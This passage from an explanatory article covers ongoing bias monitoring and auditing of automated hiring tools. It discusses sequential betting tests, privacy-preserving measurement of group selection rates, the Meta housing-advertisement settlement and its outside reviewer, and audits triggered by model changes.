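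The researchers tried the betting test on credit, health insurance and US census data, and compared it with an ordinary test run repeatedly as batches of data arrived. Without a correction for repeated testing, the ordinary test sometimes found unfairness faster, but in those cases its false-alarm rate was above 50%. When the researchers halved the significance level after each batch, the ordinary test became slow. The betting test stayed within its stated false-alarm rate and was almost always the fastest at any given rate.

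In another experiment, Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, and the betting test again performed best. They also prove that the delay in detecting such a change follows the same general formula, up to a constant factor. The experiment had a short fair period and a very large gap afterwards, so a monitor whose bets have adapted to a year of fair decisions may react more slowly. Restarting the test every month would keep the monitor responsive, but twelve fresh tests at 5% would raise the yearly risk of a false alarm back to 46%.

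An outside auditor can use sequential tests too. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes an auditor who sends a model one case at a time from a fixed collection and stops as soon as the evidence is clear, which saves money if each query costs money. Since the collection is fixed, repeating the test could reveal a change in the model but not in the applicants. If the model's owner shares scores as well as decisions, the auditor can use them, but testing the scores is only a proxy for testing the decisions.

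### Missing labels, late outcomes and cost

All of these methods need data on which group each applicant belongs to. When applicants don't state their sex or ethnicity, a monitor's figures become uncertain, as a published audit's do, and changes in who answers can create false trends. If a new application form persuades more rejected women to state their sex, women's measured selection rate will fall even though the tool treats them as before. The monitor should therefore also track how many selected and rejected applicants answer the question.

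The supermarket may need six months to judge whether the tool chose a good employee, and it can judge only the people it hired. Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable reference data as a major barrier to monitoring. Recruiters can partly solve this by reading a random sample of the rejected CVs each week without seeing the scores. This could reveal within weeks that the tool is rejecting good applicants, but if the recruiters are biased, their judgements will be too.

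Detecting bias takes longer for small employers. With ten men and ten women a week, even the well-chosen bet in the earlier example would take more than a year to detect a gap of 6 points. The provider could combine data from many small customers, but that can hide a bias that affects only some of their jobs.

Participants in the NIST workshops also complained about the cost of monitoring and the difficulty of hiring people who can do it. Some said that customers won't pay for monitoring as an extra feature. The report is good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but it doesn't measure how often monitors fail or which problem causes the most failures. It focuses on generative AI, though many of these difficulties apply to older scoring systems too.

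### Monitoring without pooling private data

The law may bar employers from collecting applicants' ethnicity, and applicants may not trust employers with it. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate selection rates by group without the employer or an outside organisation seeing any individual's data. The team included lawyers, computer scientists and staff of the Spanish job site InfoJobs.

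In this design, an applicant goes to a website run by an independent body, such as a research centre or a charity, and can choose to state her ethnicity. The website converts her answer into a code and uses a random number to split the code into two parts. If her group's code is 2 and the random number is 731, the employer receives 733 and the independent body keeps −731. The website then deletes the original answer. The two parts add up to 2, but neither reveals her ethnicity by itself.

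The two organisations then use multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets computers calculate with such shares without recombining them in the open. The employer contributes the scores and decisions. The result contains only aggregate figures, such as the selection rate of each ethnic group. Applicants who don't answer receive a dummy code, so the employer can't tell who took part.

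This protection works only if both organisations follow the procedure and don't secretly combine their shares. The totals can also reveal something about an individual if a group has only one member, so the monitor should not publish results for very small groups.

In this design, applicants are asked for consent only after they know the result, so that nobody feels pressured to answer to get the job. This could distort the figures. Suppose everyone the tool selects answers, but only half of those it rejects do. If the true selection rates are 30% for men and 24% for women, the measured rates will be 46% and 39%, and the impact ratio will rise from 0.80 to 0.84. The bias would look smaller even though men and women with the same result were equally willing to answer. He and colleagues leave open how a rejection affects people's willingness to share their data.

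The calculations were tested on 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 people, made between January and June 2024. The whole process took about 46 minutes, which is fast enough for daily or weekly monitoring. In a separate test on artificial data, the protected calculation gave practically the same results as an ordinary one.

The large test shows that the computing is feasible, but not that the arrangement protects people in practice. The company itself acted as the independent body and used only age and gender, which applicants had already given to the platform. The team has not yet shown that applicants would give their ethnicity or religion to a real outside organisation. The legal analysis predates the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, and the design relies on applicants' consent under data-protection law.

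A data scientist built the system in about five months, with help from colleagues. The team had more trouble interpreting the measures than calculating them. Suitable alarm thresholds were also hard to define, because they depend on the context and EU discrimination law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. The dashboard was therefore of limited immediate use for automatic alarms.

### Meta's housing advertisements

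A technically sound monitor can fail if the organization that runs it has reason to ignore the results. British police chiefs raised the threshold of their face-matching software to reduce its bias, then reversed the decision because they wanted more leads. A participant in the NIST workshops asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?"

A US settlement with Meta, the owner of Facebook, shows how an outside reviewer can check a company's monitoring. In June 2022 the government sued Meta over the system that decides which users see housing advertisements. It alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, such as race and sex, according to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a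 civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum.

Meta also agreed to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing advertisements and to build a new system, the Variance Reduction System. An advertiser's choices determine the eligible audience, but Meta's software selects which of those people see the advertisement. If women make up half of the eligible audience but only 35% of the people who see the advertisement, the gap is 15 percentage points. The government explained in IoT World Today's *Meta Unveils New Ad Algorithms to Settle DOJ Lawsuit* that the new system is supposed to reduce such gaps by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity. Errors in those estimates also affect the measured gaps.

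In January 2023 Meta and the government agreed on compliance targets for the system. The Justice Department announced that the agreement provided for court oversight and regular reviews until 27 June 2026. Meta therefore couldn't set itself an easy target, as a provider might under the draft European bias standard.

The reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the government accepted. It published its first report in June 2023 and four more by October 2024, about one every four months, and updated the last one in December 2024. According to one of the reports, Guidehouse first assesses how Meta calculates the compliance figures and then verifies the figures for the period. The first step matters because a company could do the arithmetic correctly every time and still be calculating the wrong figure.

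The settlement also covers advertisements that never reach the system because Meta fails to recognise them as housing advertisements. The settlement text published by the Justice Department required Meta to report to the reviewer and the government every four months on its process for identifying housing advertisements, including how many advertisements it had sampled. Without this check, the figures could improve just because Meta classified fewer advertisements as housing.

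Meta's arrangement with the Justice Department combines frequent measurement with outside verification and a court that can enforce the terms. It came about only because the government sued, so it isn't evidence that companies would accept such scrutiny voluntarily. The Justice Department page on the case lists the reports but doesn't say whether Meta met its targets. The list shows that an outsider can check a very large system several times a year, but not that housing advertisements reached people more equally.

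### Audits that follow changes

Meta's reviewer reported on a fixed schedule, but a rented language model may change the day after a report. Brundage and colleagues propose a schedule for frontier AI companies in which the timing of each check depends on how quickly what it examines changes. This schedule can also be applied to the CV tool.

| Speed of change | When to check | Example for the CV tool |
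|---|---|---|
| Slow, such as a company's governance and safety culture | A thorough review once or twice a year | Who can approve an update, and do staff follow the rules? |
| At identifiable moments, such as releases and serious incidents | A review after each event | Does a new language model change the impact ratio? |
| Constant, such as settings, outputs and how people use the system | Automated monitoring with alerts | Has women's selection rate fallen this week? |

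They also want certificates to depend on stated conditions. A certificate for the CV tool could name the model version, the instructions and the cut-off, and say which changes would require a new review. If the provider changed one of these, the certificate would be marked as uncertain or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed the change. A public register could show the certificate's current status, so applicants and customers could see whether an old report still applied.

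The main difficulty is deciding which changes matter. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this and warn auditors against overreacting. A full audit after every spelling correction would waste money and might discourage useful updates. A cheaper approach is to run the fixed test CVs after every change and commission an audit only if the results shift by more than a set amount.

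Auditors should compare each new version with the one they originally examined. If they compare it only with the previous version, small changes can add up unnoticed. For example, if a rule allows the impact ratio to fall by up to 0.05 per update, five updates that each lower it by 0.03 would all pass, even though together they would lower it from 0.95 to 0.80.

Facchini also wants re-audits to follow model changes instead of a fixed schedule, and would require providers to announce those changes. That would help, but some providers may not announce a change, or may not realise that it affects hiring decisions. In those cases, the monitor can trigger the re-audit. A yearly audit is still a useful backstop, because the applicants or the job may change gradually without any event that would prompt a review.

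Participants in the NIST workshops had no settled answer on how often to monitor, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Checking the CV tool's selection rates every hour would make little sense if only a few people apply each hour. The nightly test CVs can reveal a change in the model much sooner because the provider doesn't have to wait for applicants.

### Blind spots and dashboards

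A monitor measures only what its designers thought to include. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where data are easiest to find. The provider of the CV tool may track sex because most applicants state it, and ignore disability because few applicants disclose it.

Workshop participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less useful once people try to control it. Suppose the provider earns a bonus for keeping the overall impact ratio above 0.9. It could adjust the tool to select more women for warehouse jobs, where the supermarket needs many people anyway, and leave the bias in management jobs untouched. Monitoring each job separately would prevent this, but a provider under pressure may find another loophole. Gaming the measures is harder when an auditor chooses some of them independently and doesn't announce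 them in advance.

Companies also have commercial reasons to present monitoring as proof of fairness. The industry partners of He and colleagues wanted dashboards that could document compliance with the AI Act and help them stand out from competitors. Using the same figures internally and for regulators saves work. But whoever designs such a dashboard has a reason to choose measures that look good, and a regulator who sees only the dashboard may never learn what it leaves out.

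Monitoring can detect a gap but cannot show whether it is justified. If the CV tool favours people who can work at night, and this excludes more women than men, someone has to ask whether the job requires night work and whether the supermarket could organise it differently. He and colleagues point out that a court may find discrimination even if a system meets a fairness measure, and may accept a disparity if the employer has a good enough reason for it. They therefore treat the alarms as signs of risk and leave the legal judgement to people.

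Replacing the dashboard with an outside auditor may not solve the problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's September 2026 article *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". An auditor who only confirms that the dashboard's numbers are correct adds little if the company chose the wrong things to measure.

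An auditor can also test the monitor itself. The auditor could lower some women's scores by a known amount in a copy of the system and see whether the alarm goes off, how long it takes, and what the staff do next. If nobody responds, the supermarket learns of the monitor's failure before a real fault affects any applicants. The auditor can also interview rejected applicants and recruiters about problems that nobody has thought to measure, and the provider can then add checks for some of these to the monitor.
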